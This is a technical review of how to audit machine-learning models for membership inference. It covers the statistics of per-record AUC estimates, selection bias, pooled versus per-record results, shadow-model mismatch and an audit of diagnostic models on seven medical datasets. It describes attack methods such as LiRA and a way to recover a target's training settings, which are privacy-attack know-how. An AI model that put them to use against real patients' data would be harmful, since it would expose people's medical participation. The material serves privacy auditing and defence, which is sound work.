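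The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is a reasonable 95% interval for an AUC near 0.5. Hanley and McNeil found that estimates of an AUC near 1 were skewed towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval fits poorly there and may extend above 1. Held and Rueeger avoid this by calculating the interval for the standardised distance between the two means and then converting its ends to AUCs. With 200 models and an AUC of 0.95, their method gives an interval of about 0.93 to 0.97. This is slightly too narrow because the method treats the standard deviation as known.

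Showing that one person is more exposed than another takes more models than most audits have. According to Hanley and McNeil, a study needs 176 subjects in each group to have an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.90 from one of 0.825. For an audit, that means 352 models per record. They assume separate subjects for the two AUCs, but in a half-split experiment both AUCs come from the same models, so the auditor should resample the models and recalculate the difference between the AUCs each time.

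### The limit at low false-positive rates

If an auditor sees no false alarms among 100 OUT models, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the record's FPR is about 3%, because a true FPR of 3% would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor therefore can't conclude that the FPR is below 1%. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of OUT models, so showing that a record's FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 OUT models with no false alarms.

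The auditor could instead calculate the TPR at 0.1% FPR from the fitted normal curves. But even if the distributions really are normal, a standard deviation estimated from 100 OUT models is typically wrong by about 7%. If the auditor estimated Alice's OUT standard deviation as 1.4 instead of 1.5, the calculated TPR would be 9% instead of 5%. An estimate of 1.6 would give 3%.

With a few hundred models, it is safer to report the TPR at an FPR of 5% or 10%, along with the counts. Even then, ten false alarms in 100 OUT models are consistent with a true FPR of about 5% to 18%.

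A lower bound on ε is particularly sensitive to small counts because calculating it involves dividing by the FPR. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an attack that correctly identifies one member and answers "non-member" in every other trial. The measured FPR is zero, so the bound is infinite. Two more trials could add a false positive and a missed member, which would make the TPR and FPR equal and leave no evidence of leakage.

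The usual remedy is to replace the measured TPR with a lower Clopper–Pearson limit and the measured FPR with an upper one, both computed directly from the binomial distribution. If an attack is right about all 200 models, these limits are 97% and 3%, and the bound on ε is ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the two together have about 90%. For 95% overall, the auditor needs stricter limits, which lower the bound to 3.3.

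The best possible lower bound on ε rises only with the logarithm of the number of models. Even a perfect attack needs about 18,000 models to refute a claim of ε = 8 with δ = 0.

Imperfect attacks give weaker lower bounds on ε. Suppose that 31 of Alice's 100 IN models and one of her 100 OUT models exceed the threshold. The measured rates suggest an ε of at least 3.4, but the confidence limits support only 1.6. A low bound does not prove privacy, as *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) points out.

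Other statistical methods can give higher bounds from the same models. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes one that replaces the two separate limits with a single interval for the ratio of the rates. It also cautions that bounds from different methods may not be directly comparable, because the intervals do not all have the same statistical meaning.

The auditor also has to match the bound to the right definition of DP. In a half-split experiment, if an independent coin toss decides whether each model trains on each record, the bound applies to adding or removing a record. If every half has the same size, leaving Alice's record out means including someone else's, so the bound applies to replacing a record.

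### Why the highest score is usually too high

An audit of a whole dataset usually ends with a list of the most exposed people. Suppose an auditor scores 50,000 records with 200 models, and none of the records is exposed. Every true AUC is 0.5, but the estimates have a standard error of 0.041, so the highest will be around 0.67.

With 16 models, about four of the 50,000 records will have an AUC of exactly 1 by chance, because a harmless record has a one in 12,870 chance that all eight of its IN scores are higher than all eight of its OUT scores. The records share models, so these chance results may cluster in some audits, but their average number stays the same.

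The same problem arises whenever an auditor picks the highest of several estimates. Knolle and colleagues, for example, give each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records. If a patient has 20 harmless records and the errors in their estimated AUCs are independent, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.58 on average when each is based on 200 models. The effect is smaller if the records are similar, because their errors will be similar.

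Choosing the best threshold for a single record also inflates the result. With 200 models, an auditor who tries every threshold on a record with no exposure will find one with an accuracy of about 54%, on average.

In real data, some records are genuinely more exposed than others, so the top of the list is a mixture of exposure and luck. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* shows how much the list can change. Its researchers, Jebreel and colleagues, ran an experiment with 256 models on CIFAR-10 12 times with different seeds. In each run, they ranked the 50,000 training images by the difference between the median log likelihood ratio of the IN models and that of the OUT models:

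| List from each run | Records per list | Shared by two runs, on average | Shared by all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 500 | 330 | 134 |
| Top 0.1% | 50 | 26 | 6 |

About a third of the images in the top 1% (500 images) in one run were missing from the top 1% in another. The rankings still reflect real differences between images, because two random lists of 500 would share only about five.

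Lists based on a threshold were less stable across runs than ranked lists. When the researchers flagged every image detected at an FPR of 0.001%, 367 images appeared in all 12 runs and 4,833 appeared in at least one. When they used ranked lists long enough to have about the same number in common, 368 images appeared in all 12 runs but only 2,280 appeared in at least one.

Results still vary between runs when a record must have no false alarms. The researchers also looked for images that LiRA detected in at least 64 of 128 IN models with no false alarms among the 128 OUT models. On average, 401 images met this standard in at least one of the 12 runs, and none met it in all 12. Some of this instability comes from the rule. A record with a true FPR of 0.5% has about a 53% chance of producing no false alarms in one run, but less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing none in all 12.

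### Checking the flagged records

The most reliable way to remove this bias is to train new models and score the flagged records again. In a half-split experiment, the auditor can retest every flagged record at once with 200 new models. The auditor should report only the new scores, since averaging them with the old ones would bring back part of the bias.

Retesting a longer list takes almost no extra work and makes the auditor less likely to overlook someone. In the repeated CIFAR-10 experiment, some images made the top 1% in other runs but missed it in a given run. About 70% of these were still in that run's top 3%, and about 90% were in its top 6%. An auditor who wants to find the 500 most exposed people could therefore retest the top 3,000.

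The auditor still has to correct for multiple tests when using fresh models. If the auditor retests 500 harmless records, a test at the 5% level will falsely flag about 25 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. With 200 fresh models, a record would then need an AUC of about 0.65 to be flagged on a list of 500, or about 0.67 on a list of 3,000. Without a second batch, the auditor would have to correct for all 50,000 records, which would raise the requirement to about 0.69.

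Passing this test shows only that a record's true AUC is above 0.5. A record on the list of 500 would need an estimate of roughly 0.92 to show that its true AUC is above 0.8. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged records, which may suit an auditor who only wants to decide whom to protect first. Unlike Bonferroni's, its usual guarantee depends on how the tests are related.

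DP auditors need fresh models too, because they often try many attacks and settings before choosing the most revealing combination. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) describes a two-phase audit. The researchers first trained 2,000 models for each combination of settings, half on each of two neighbouring datasets, and chose the combination that made the two groups easiest to tell apart. They then trained a much larger set with those settings and calculated the bound on ε from 980,000 models, with 99.9% confidence.

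### Why pooled results mislead

Most evaluations pool the scores of many records to measure very low FPRs without thousands of models. With 25,000 non-members, an evaluator can measure an FPR of 0.1% on a single model, because that rate corresponds to 25 false alarms. But the pooled TPR may be very different from the risk to any one member.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) compared pooled and per-image attack success using 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images. They used 64 models to fit LiRA and attacked the other 19,936. When they pooled the scores of all 50,000 images within each attacked model, the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. They then used the same scores to draw a separate ROC curve for each image, and the most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9% at the same FPR.

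That figure is the highest among 50,000 images, but it is too high to be due to chance. Each image had almost 10,000 OUT models, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about ten false alarms, and an image that wasn't vulnerable would have a TPR of about 0.1%. Many of the most vulnerable images were mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck", or unusual, such as a boat on land.

Aerni and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a "name and shame" algorithm that outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. It exposes that person completely. But in a pooled evaluation of 50,000 records, the TPR would exceed the FPR by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, and adding more people to the dataset would make the algorithm look even safer.

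Pooling only the most exposed records doesn't fix this. When Aerni and colleagues pooled the 500 most exposed images, the TPR was 63%, still far below 99.9%, because exposure falls steeply even within the top 500. They got much closer to the worst case with only 64 models by using 500 canaries, which were images with random wrong labels. Random labels work well because learning one doesn't help a model predict another, whereas 500 pictures of boats on land would stop being unusual. But canaries only show how badly a training method can expose someone, not which real people it exposes.

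Pooling also affects comparisons between defences. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences without formal guarantees, using canaries and attacks adapted to each defence. They measured about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had, and the defences ranked in a different order.

Confidence intervals for pooled results also need to account for dependence between scores. If an auditor scores 500 records on one model, an unusual training run can affect all 500 scores. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) notes that the TPR and FPR estimates in this setting don't come from independent samples, so the usual method for bounding ε has no theoretical justification.

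### One threshold, many false-positive rates

Jälkö and colleagues also point out that pooling can hide large differences between records. They prove that the pooled FPR at any threshold is the average of the records' individual FPRs. For example, if 1% of the records have an FPR of 10% and the rest have an FPR of zero, the pooled FPR is 0.1%. An attacker who relied on that figure would wrongly identify non-members in the 1% group as members 100 times as often as expected.

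Their remedy is to rescale each record's logits using its own OUT models. If s is the logit, the new score is

$$s' = \text{sign}(\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})\,\frac{s-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}.$$

The sign reverses the scale for any record whose logit tends to fall when the model trains on it. If the OUT logits are normal, every record's OUT scores now follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives every record an FPR of 1%. For Alice, that threshold corresponds to a logit of 4.49 and gives the 31% TPR in the first table. The pooled TPR is then the average of the records' TPRs at that FPR.

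Jälkö and colleagues tested the method on models trained on the Adult census data and on image classifiers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They used 4,096 models to measure each record's TPR separately at an FPR of 1%, then averaged the results. Ordinary pooling of LiRA scores overestimated this average in every setting, while the rescaled scores came close to it with as few as 64 models. Correcting for drawing all the training sets from one finite pool lowered the estimates but didn't change this pattern.

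Ordinary pooling probably gives a higher TPR because a single threshold on the likelihood ratio allows more false alarms for records where doing so adds the most correct identifications. Pooling may fairly represent an attacker who has a long list of names and cares only about the total number of errors. It is less suitable for comparing how well two training methods protect people, since part of the difference in TPR may come from how each method spreads the false alarms across records.

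The rescaling depends on the OUT logits being close to normally distributed, particularly in the upper tail. An auditor can check this by counting each record's false alarms at the common threshold in a separate batch of models. Even when the rescaling works perfectly, the result is an average, and Jälkö and colleagues warn against using it to judge the risk to the most exposed person.

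## Errors that make the estimates too high or too low

Training more models reduces the random error in a record's AUC but does not change other errors. For example, a half-split experiment with a million models would still overstate average-dataset risk, because all of its training sets come from one limited pool of records.

### A limited pool of records

In the definition of average-dataset risk, the other training records are new in every round, but most pairs of half-split models share about half of their training records. The models therefore vary less than they would with fresh data, so the IN and OUT scores overlap less and the estimated risk to the record is too high.

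Jälkö and colleagues estimate the size of this error with a standard result from survey sampling. If each model trains on N records from a pool of N₊, the variance that comes from the choice of records is roughly

$$\text{Var}_{\text{pool}} \approx \left(1-\frac{N}{N_+}\right)\text{Var}_{\text{fresh}}.$$

For half-splits, the variance factor is 0.5, so the IN and OUT standard deviations shrink by up to 29%. The distance between the means stays the same, so a true AUC of 0.76 can be estimated as 0.84.

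The simple correction is to divide the observed variances by the factor before putting them into the Gaussian AUC formula. To correct an ROC curve, the auditor also has to divide each score's distance from its group's mean by the square root of the factor, which spreads out the scores. An attacker couldn't do this, because it requires knowing which models are IN and which are OUT.

The simple correction goes too far if some of the variance comes from the random seed, since the size of the pool has no effect on that part. Jälkö and colleagues therefore split the variance in two:

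$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \left(1-\frac{N}{N_+}\right)\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}.$$

Measuring the variance at two pool sizes, with the training set size fixed, gives two equations for the two unknowns. Suppose a record's scores have a variance of 8.5 when the models train on 5,000 of 10,000 records, and 5.8 when they train on 5,000 of 6,250. The factors are 0.5 and 0.2, so the data part is (8.5 − 5.8)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 9, and the rest is 8.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 4. With fresh data, the variance would be 9 + 4 = 13, whereas the simple correction gives 8.5/0.5 = 17.

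This decomposed correction requires a second batch of models, and the difference between two variance estimates is noisier than either estimate. With 1,000 models in each batch, the estimate of 9 would typically be off by about 2. An auditor who can't train the second batch can report both the uncorrected AUC and the one with the simple correction. If the formula above holds, the true AUC lies between them, apart from random error.

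Jälkö and colleagues tested both corrections on 100 target records from each of two datasets. For the Adult census data, they used TabPFN, a pretrained model that reads the training records as input instead of updating its weights. For PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph node tissue images, they retrained the last layer of the image network ViT-B-16. Each model had 1,000 training records, and they varied the size of the pool so that these records made up between 10% and 90% of it. For comparison, they trained separate models for each target, drawing the other records from a much larger dataset.

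The uncorrected mean AUC was too high on both datasets, and the error grew as the training sets took up a larger fraction of the pool. On PatchCamelyon, either correction brought the mean close to the comparison figure. On Adult, the simple correction tended to make the mean too low when that fraction was large, while the decomposed correction generally stayed closer to the comparison figure. One would expect this if more of the variance on Adult came from something other than the choice of records.

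### The opposite error for fixed-dataset risk

If the auditor wants the fixed-dataset risk, the same half-split variance is too large, because with fixed data the choice of records should add no variance at all. Take the record above, with a data variance of 9 and a training variance of 4 in both groups, and suppose that its IN mean is 5 higher than its OUT mean:

| Other training records | Variance | AUC |
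|---|---|---|
| The same for every model | 4 | 0.96 |
| A random half of one pool | 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 | 0.89 |
| Fresh for every model | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0.84 |

The half-split estimate of 0.89 is too high for one kind of risk and too low for the other. Correcting for the finite pool would move the estimate further from the fixed-dataset figure.

The mean shift is 5 throughout the table, but in practice it depends on the other records. If the data holder's dataset contains a near-copy of the target, the shift might be only 1, which would give a fixed-dataset AUC of 0.64. An auditor therefore can't calculate a fixed-dataset AUC by subtracting the data variance from a half-split result. For the few records where the difference matters, the auditor can run a leave-one-out experiment instead.

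### Training on half the data

A record usually has more influence in a smaller dataset, so estimates from models trained on half the records tend to overstate the risk from a released model trained on all of them.

*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) derives how vulnerability depends on S, the number of training examples per class, for a simple classifier. The classifier averages the training examples of each class and scores a new record by how well it matches each average. One record makes up 1/S of its class average, so its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/S. The random variation from the other examples shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√S. For large S, the attacker's advantage at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) therefore falls in proportion to 1/√S.

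According to this rule, training on half the data overstates the advantage by about 41%. If an attack has a TPR of 11% at an FPR of 1% with 500 examples per class, its TPR would be about 8% with 1,000 examples per class.

Tobaben and colleagues observed a similar power law in image classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained networks. But the risk to the most vulnerable record fell more slowly, so applying the power law to the most vulnerable people could make them look safer than they are. The researchers also warn that the power law may not hold for large networks trained from scratch, where a record's effect may not shrink to zero.

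An auditor can measure the effect of training-set size by running half-split experiments on pools of different sizes, such as 2,500 records out of 5,000 and 5,000 out of 10,000. The sampling factor is 0.5 in both, so a change in the AUC comes mainly from the size of the training sets. Comparing 50% and 90% of the same pool would change both the sampling factor and the training-set size. For fixed-dataset risk, though, larger fractions help because they make the training sets more like the full dataset and more like each other, but they also leave fewer OUT models for each record.

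### Models that don't match the released one

An audit also goes wrong if its models come from a different training recipe than the released model. The error can go either way, and matching the released model's accuracy doesn't rule it out. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* gives these results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10:

| Training recipe | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
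|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the original LiRA experiments | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| More augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Similar measures, with a different, pretrained network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The first two recipes produce almost equally accurate models, but the attack detects nearly four times as many members under the first. An auditor who left out the data holder's augmentation and dropout would greatly overstate the risk. To catch this mismatch, the auditor should compare the stand-in models' losses with the released model's on both training and test records.

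Shadow models that don't match the target model usually weaken the attack, so an audit that uses them will underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) measured this on fine-tuned image classifiers in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*. Tuning the shadow models for accuracy, instead of using the target's learning rate and batch size, reduced LiRA's average TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to a quarter of what it had been. Giving the shadow models a different architecture cut the TPR by about 93%.

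An attacker who knows the target model's architecture but not its training settings can still recover most of the attack's lost strength. The attacker first tunes models on several of their own datasets to get a list of candidate settings, then trains a model with each candidate. They query the target and these models on the same records, fit a normal distribution to each model's losses, and choose the candidate whose distribution is closest to the target's. In experiments with 16 or more candidates, the attack was about as strong as one that used the true settings. Keeping the settings secret therefore offers little protection, and an outside auditor without the training code can use the same method.

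In other experiments, the effect of a mismatch varied. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023), LiRA usually became only slightly weaker when the shadow models were from the same network family as the target, but it could become much weaker when they were from a different family. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports a test that combined three mismatches. The shadow models had a different architecture and optimiser from the target, and trained on 50% of the data while the target trained on 35%. Every attack became weaker.

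*Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports that changing the shadow model's architecture barely affected an attack that uses a trained classifier. On one image dataset, the attack's score fell only from 0.954 to 0.947. An attack that succeeds this often probably relies on a large difference between members and non-members, which a shadow model can reproduce even if it only roughly imitates the target. Detecting a few members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% probably requires a shadow model that matches the target much more closely.

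Even when the recipes match, a threshold chosen on shadow models may not give the intended FPR on the target. Jebreel and colleagues set thresholds for an FPR of 0.001% on CIFAR-10 models trained with the second recipe in the table. The actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied widely between target models. If 1% of the people on the attacker's list were members, an average of 67% of the attack's "member" verdicts would be correct, compared with 100% when thresholds were set on each target's own labelled outputs. Evaluators who set thresholds on the target's labelled outputs therefore overstate how far a real attacker could trust a positive result.

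### Near-copies and related records

If a hospital has five scans of one patient, an experiment that treats each scan as a separate record will probably understate the patient's exposure. In a half-split experiment, 94% of the OUT models for one scan will have been trained on at least one of the other four. Their outputs on that scan may be close to those of the IN models, which makes the scan look safe. The auditor can avoid this by including or leaving out all of a patient's scans together.

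Near-copies from different people are harder to handle. Suppose Bob's record is almost the same as Alice's. A half-split experiment combines results from models trained with and without Bob's record, so its estimate of Alice's vulnerability can be too high or too low for the dataset the data holder will use.

An auditor can check for this without training more models. The auditor takes the models that didn't train on Alice's record, splits them by whether they trained on Bob's, and compares the two groups' scores on Alice's record. A clear difference means that Bob's record can stand in for hers. To limit the number of tests, the auditor can check only each target's closest neighbours.

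Related records also weaken the guarantee of differential privacy, which covers one record at a time. If a patient has five records, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 5 for the patient. With δ = 0, this raises the upper bound on an attack's TPR at an FPR of 1% from 2.7% to 99.3%.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, give an extreme example in which all n records from a given source are identical. An attacker who knows that one of them is in the training data then knows what the whole dataset contains. Applying the DP guarantee once per record limits the likelihood ratio only to e^(nε). With 100 records and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, compared with about 1.1 for independent records. Humphries and colleagues stress that this isn't a flaw in DP, which was never meant to hide what the other records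 reveal. In a leave-one-out experiment the other records don't change, so the usual bound of e^ε still applies.

### Members and non-members from different sources

Many evaluations compare one trained model's outputs on members and non-members. If all the members come from one hospital and the non-members from others, an attack can score well by recognising the hospital.

Humphries and colleagues tested how much such differences matter, using simple loss thresholds and, where they had enough data, an attack with five shadow models. They removed exact duplicates, so repeated rows don't affect the results. In the most artificial test, they split the Adult records into two groups with a clustering algorithm, trained on one group, and used the other as non-members. At ε = 1 and above, the attacks distinguished members from non-members almost perfectly, exceeding the DP bound for independent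 records.

More natural differences between members and non-members had smaller effects. When the researchers trained on heart patients from one hospital and used patients from three others as non-members, the attack did better than when they shuffled all four groups together. It also did better when members and non-members came from two versions of the 1994 US census data that different researchers had prepared.

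The error can also make the attack look weaker. In another test, the training data was entirely male and the non-members were half female. The model predicted women's incomes more accurately than men's, so non-members had lower losses on average and the loss attack did worse than guessing.

Humphries and colleagues conclude that evaluations with independent records underestimate the risk. This criticism is fair if the attacker doesn't already know which hospital each person attended, because revealing the hospital can itself be harmful. But an attacker who can infer the hospital may still be unable to tell which of its patients were in the training data. To check, an auditor can run the attack on patients of the same hospital whose records the model never used. If the attack flags them as often as it flags members, it is detecting which hospital a patient attended rather than whether their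 record was used in training.

Another good check is to shuffle the members and non-members and train again. Any drop in the attack's success suggests that the two groups came from different sources. This problem mostly disappears in a leave-one-out or half-split experiment, because every IN and OUT score for a target comes from the same record. It can return if the auditor trains the OUT models on another hospital's data or always replaces the target with a record from a different source.

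### Weak attacks

Even after removing the other errors, the auditor has measured only one attack, and a better attack might infer membership more accurately. The result is therefore a lower bound on the record's exposure, with some sampling error. An AUC of 0.55 shows some leakage, but it doesn't rule out an attack with an AUC of 0.95.

Information is often first lost when the auditor summarises the model's outputs. Jälkö and colleagues cite a theorem that processing a model's output cannot make IN and OUT models easier to tell apart than they were from the output itself. A reversible step such as the logit keeps all the information in the confidence score, but rounding the score or keeping only the predicted label can lose some of it.

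The choice of attack can decide whether a model looks safe. On the pretrained CIFAR-10 models in the earlier table, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.50 and a TPR of 0.10% at an FPR of 0.1%, the same as guessing, so an auditor who had tried only this attack would have found no leakage. Online LiRA had a TPR of 0.52% on the same models. Using one variance for all records raised this to 0.83%, even though there were 256 models.

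To fix this, the auditor can try several attacks on the saved outputs. But picking the highest result for each record brings back the selection effect, so the auditor should choose the attack using one batch of models and report its result on another.

### Attacks that disagree

Different attacks often flag different people. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* compares seven attacks on the same target models, with six runs of each attack. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of members that both runs detected by the number that at least one of them detected. At an FPR of 10%, runs of the same attack had an average agreement below 0.4, except for a simple loss threshold, which has no randomness and always gives the same answer. (Jebreel and colleagues cite this result as if the FPR had been 0.1%.)

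Runs of the same attack disagreed mostly because they divided the data among the shadow models differently. Changing the shadow models' initial weights altered the agreement by no more than 0.05. Different attacks agreed even less, particularly on the members that each attack detected in all six of its runs, where agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of attacks.

Some disagreement between runs is normal even when an attack measures real exposure. Suppose 100 records are equally exposed and each run has a 50% chance of detecting each one. Two independent runs will both detect about 25 records, and at least one run will detect about 75, so the agreement is only about 0.33 (25/75). Low agreement may therefore mean that many records are at moderate risk. Runs can also agree perfectly when the attack is poor, as with the loss threshold.

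Combining attacks can reveal more members. The same researchers ran four attacks several times each and flagged a record if most runs of any one attack flagged it. On CIFAR-10, this detected 5.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for the best single run. However, their version of LiRA used only 20 shadow models, so part of the gain may come from compensating for weak individual attacks.

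Changes to the training recipe add to the disagreement between runs. Jebreel and colleagues found that when they combined runs with different architectures, batch sizes and augmentation, only 2.5% of the images flagged in any run were flagged in all of them. Rankings of all 50,000 images were much steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between two runs when only the seed changed.

Retraining the target model can also shift the results of every attack at once. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), one attack on a language model fine-tuned on clinical notes had AUCs of 0.88, 0.83 and 0.83 with three training seeds. Resampling the test records gave a standard error of only about 0.002 for each AUC, because resampling captures uncertainty from the choice of records but not variation between trained models.

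## An audit of seven medical datasets from start to finish

Knolle and colleagues used the half-split design to audit diagnostic models trained on seven clinical datasets. They wanted to measure each patient's vulnerability, but many patients had several records, so they adapted both the sampling and the scoring.

### The data and the models

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict | Diagnostic AUC |
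|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 findings | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 findings | 0.851 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.936 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a tumour | 0.872 |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Eye disease and its stage | 0.817 |
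| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions | 0.916 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital | 0.815 |

The last column measures the models' performance on their medical task, not the success of an attack. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 small networks of about 1.5 million parameters, each on all the records of a random half of the patients. Every patient therefore had 100 IN models and 100 OUT models.

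Overfitted models would have exaggerated the risk, so the researchers tuned the training settings for accuracy on unseen data, used weight decay, and kept the version of each model that generalised best. The models came within a few percentage points of published results, even though each was trained on only half the data. These precautions partly address the criticism in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier evaluations attacked models that were overconfident on their training data.

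All the experiments together, including those with larger models and with differential privacy, would take about 900 hours on a single A100 GPU. The researchers saved time by shrinking most images to 64 × 64 pixels and using lower-precision arithmetic. A leave-one-out experiment with 100 IN models and 100 OUT models per patient would have required training about 6.5 million models for CheXpert alone.

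### From records to patients

The membership score was the logit of a model's confidence in the correct label. For models trained on altered copies of the images, the researchers queried each model with 16 altered copies and averaged the results.

Chest X-rays needed an extra step because one image can show several conditions, and the models give each condition its own probability. The researchers converted these outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, then added up those for the conditions present in the image. An attacker who sees the original probabilities can do the same.

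The researchers used the Gaussian formula to calculate an AUC for each record from the IN and OUT logits. A patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since recognising one record is enough to reveal that the patient took part.

In early experiments, the researchers sampled records instead of patients. This understated the risk to people with several similar records, because most OUT models for one record had trained on others from the same person. EMBED has more than 18 mammograms per woman on average. If a separate coin toss decided whether to include each image, then for a woman with 18 images, only one in 131,072 OUT models for a given mammogram would have trained on none of her other 17.

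With patient-level sampling, the IN models for a patient with 18 mammograms train on all 18, and her OUT models train on none. The AUC for one mammogram then measures how well an attacker can infer her participation from that image. Training on the other 17 can raise this AUC, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding that one image.

Taking the highest score can still understate what an attacker could do with several records. Suppose a patient has four records, each with an AUC of 0.76, and their scores vary independently. An attacker who added up the four scores would reach an AUC of 0.92. Real scores from one patient are probably correlated, which reduces the gain. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) found that attacks that averaged over all of a patient's records revealed more than attacks on single records.

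### Near-perfect success for a few patients

Knolle and colleagues pooled the records and ran LiRA in the usual way, with 190 shadow models against each of ten targets. The results were close to guessing, but the scores for individual patients showed a small, highly vulnerable group in every dataset.

The size of the vulnerable group depended heavily on the model. For the skin images, the researchers also tried a larger residual network and a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

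| Model | Share with an AUC of at least 0.95 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | None | 0 |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| Vision transformer, 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

The researchers attribute the increase to model capacity, but the last two rows use the same transformer design. The hundredfold jump between them came with sharper images, which may contain more detail unique to one photograph. The 128-pixel transformer had also been trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs before it was trained on skin images. All the models used the training settings from the researchers' initial tuning, so better settings might have reduced memorisation in the larger ones.

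Risk also rose with model size on CheXpert, though it was generally lower. The transformers there carried more risk than the residual networks and diagnosed less well.

### Who is most exposed

To compare groups of patients, the researchers took the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in a dataset and counted how many came from each group. If O is that count and E is the count expected from the group's share of the whole dataset, then

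$$\text{relative change} = \frac{O-E}{E}, \qquad \text{Pearson residual} = \frac{O-E}{\sqrt{E}}.$$

The residual takes group size into account. Four records where one was expected is a relative change of +300% but a residual of only 3, while 500 where 400 were expected is +25% with a residual of 5. These were some of the relative changes:

| Dataset | Group | Change among the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
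| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | +126% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Black patients | +31% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with cancer | +18% |
| EMBED | Mammograms with a finding suspicious of cancer | +1,179% |
| EMBED | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| EMBED | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |
| EMBED | Benign findings | +60% |

A change of +1,179% means suspicious mammograms were about 13 times as common in the top 1% as in the dataset, so about 13% of them were in that top 1%. The same calculation gives 2.3% for Medicaid records, so most records in both groups were outside the top 1%. The EMBED models were trained only to predict breast density, without access to the tumour findings, but the findings still identified unusual images.

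Large positive residuals occurred mostly in groups with less than 20% of a dataset's records. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why smaller groups would be more exposed and finds the same pattern across several datasets. But group size can't be the whole explanation, since it correlated only weakly to moderately with the residuals. The number of records per patient may also matter. Patients who frequently visit an emergency department have more records in the IN models, so if Medicaid patients return more often, that could explain part of their +126%.

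Differences between groups were statistically significant in 13 of the 17 comparisons, but the tests treat records as independent. The top 1% of EMBED is about 3,600 mammograms, which could come from as few as 200 women if all of each woman's images were exposed. The p-values are therefore probably too small. Counting each patient once would give a fairer test.

### What an attacker needs to know

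An attacker may have only part of a patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that membership inference would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information about the person.

Knolle and colleagues tested this on two datasets by replacing parts of each record with zeros before querying the models. In one test on MIMIC-IV-ED, they kept only 20 of the 64 features, including age, sex, vital signs and the main complaint. In one test on PTB-XL, they kept a single lead of the 12-lead electrocardiogram. The attack generally became weaker, but its AUC was still high for some patients. An attacker might do better by filling the gaps with plausible values instead of zeros.

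*Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, gives a hypothetical example of the harm a successful attack could do, in which an insurer raises a former cancer patient's premiums after someone discovers that her data was used to train a tumour model.

### Models trained with differential privacy

The researchers retrained the PTB-XL and EMBED models with record-level differential privacy at several values of ε. Patients' scores fell as ε decreased. Most scores stayed below the highest AUC that the guarantee allows, but some exceeded it at ε = 1.

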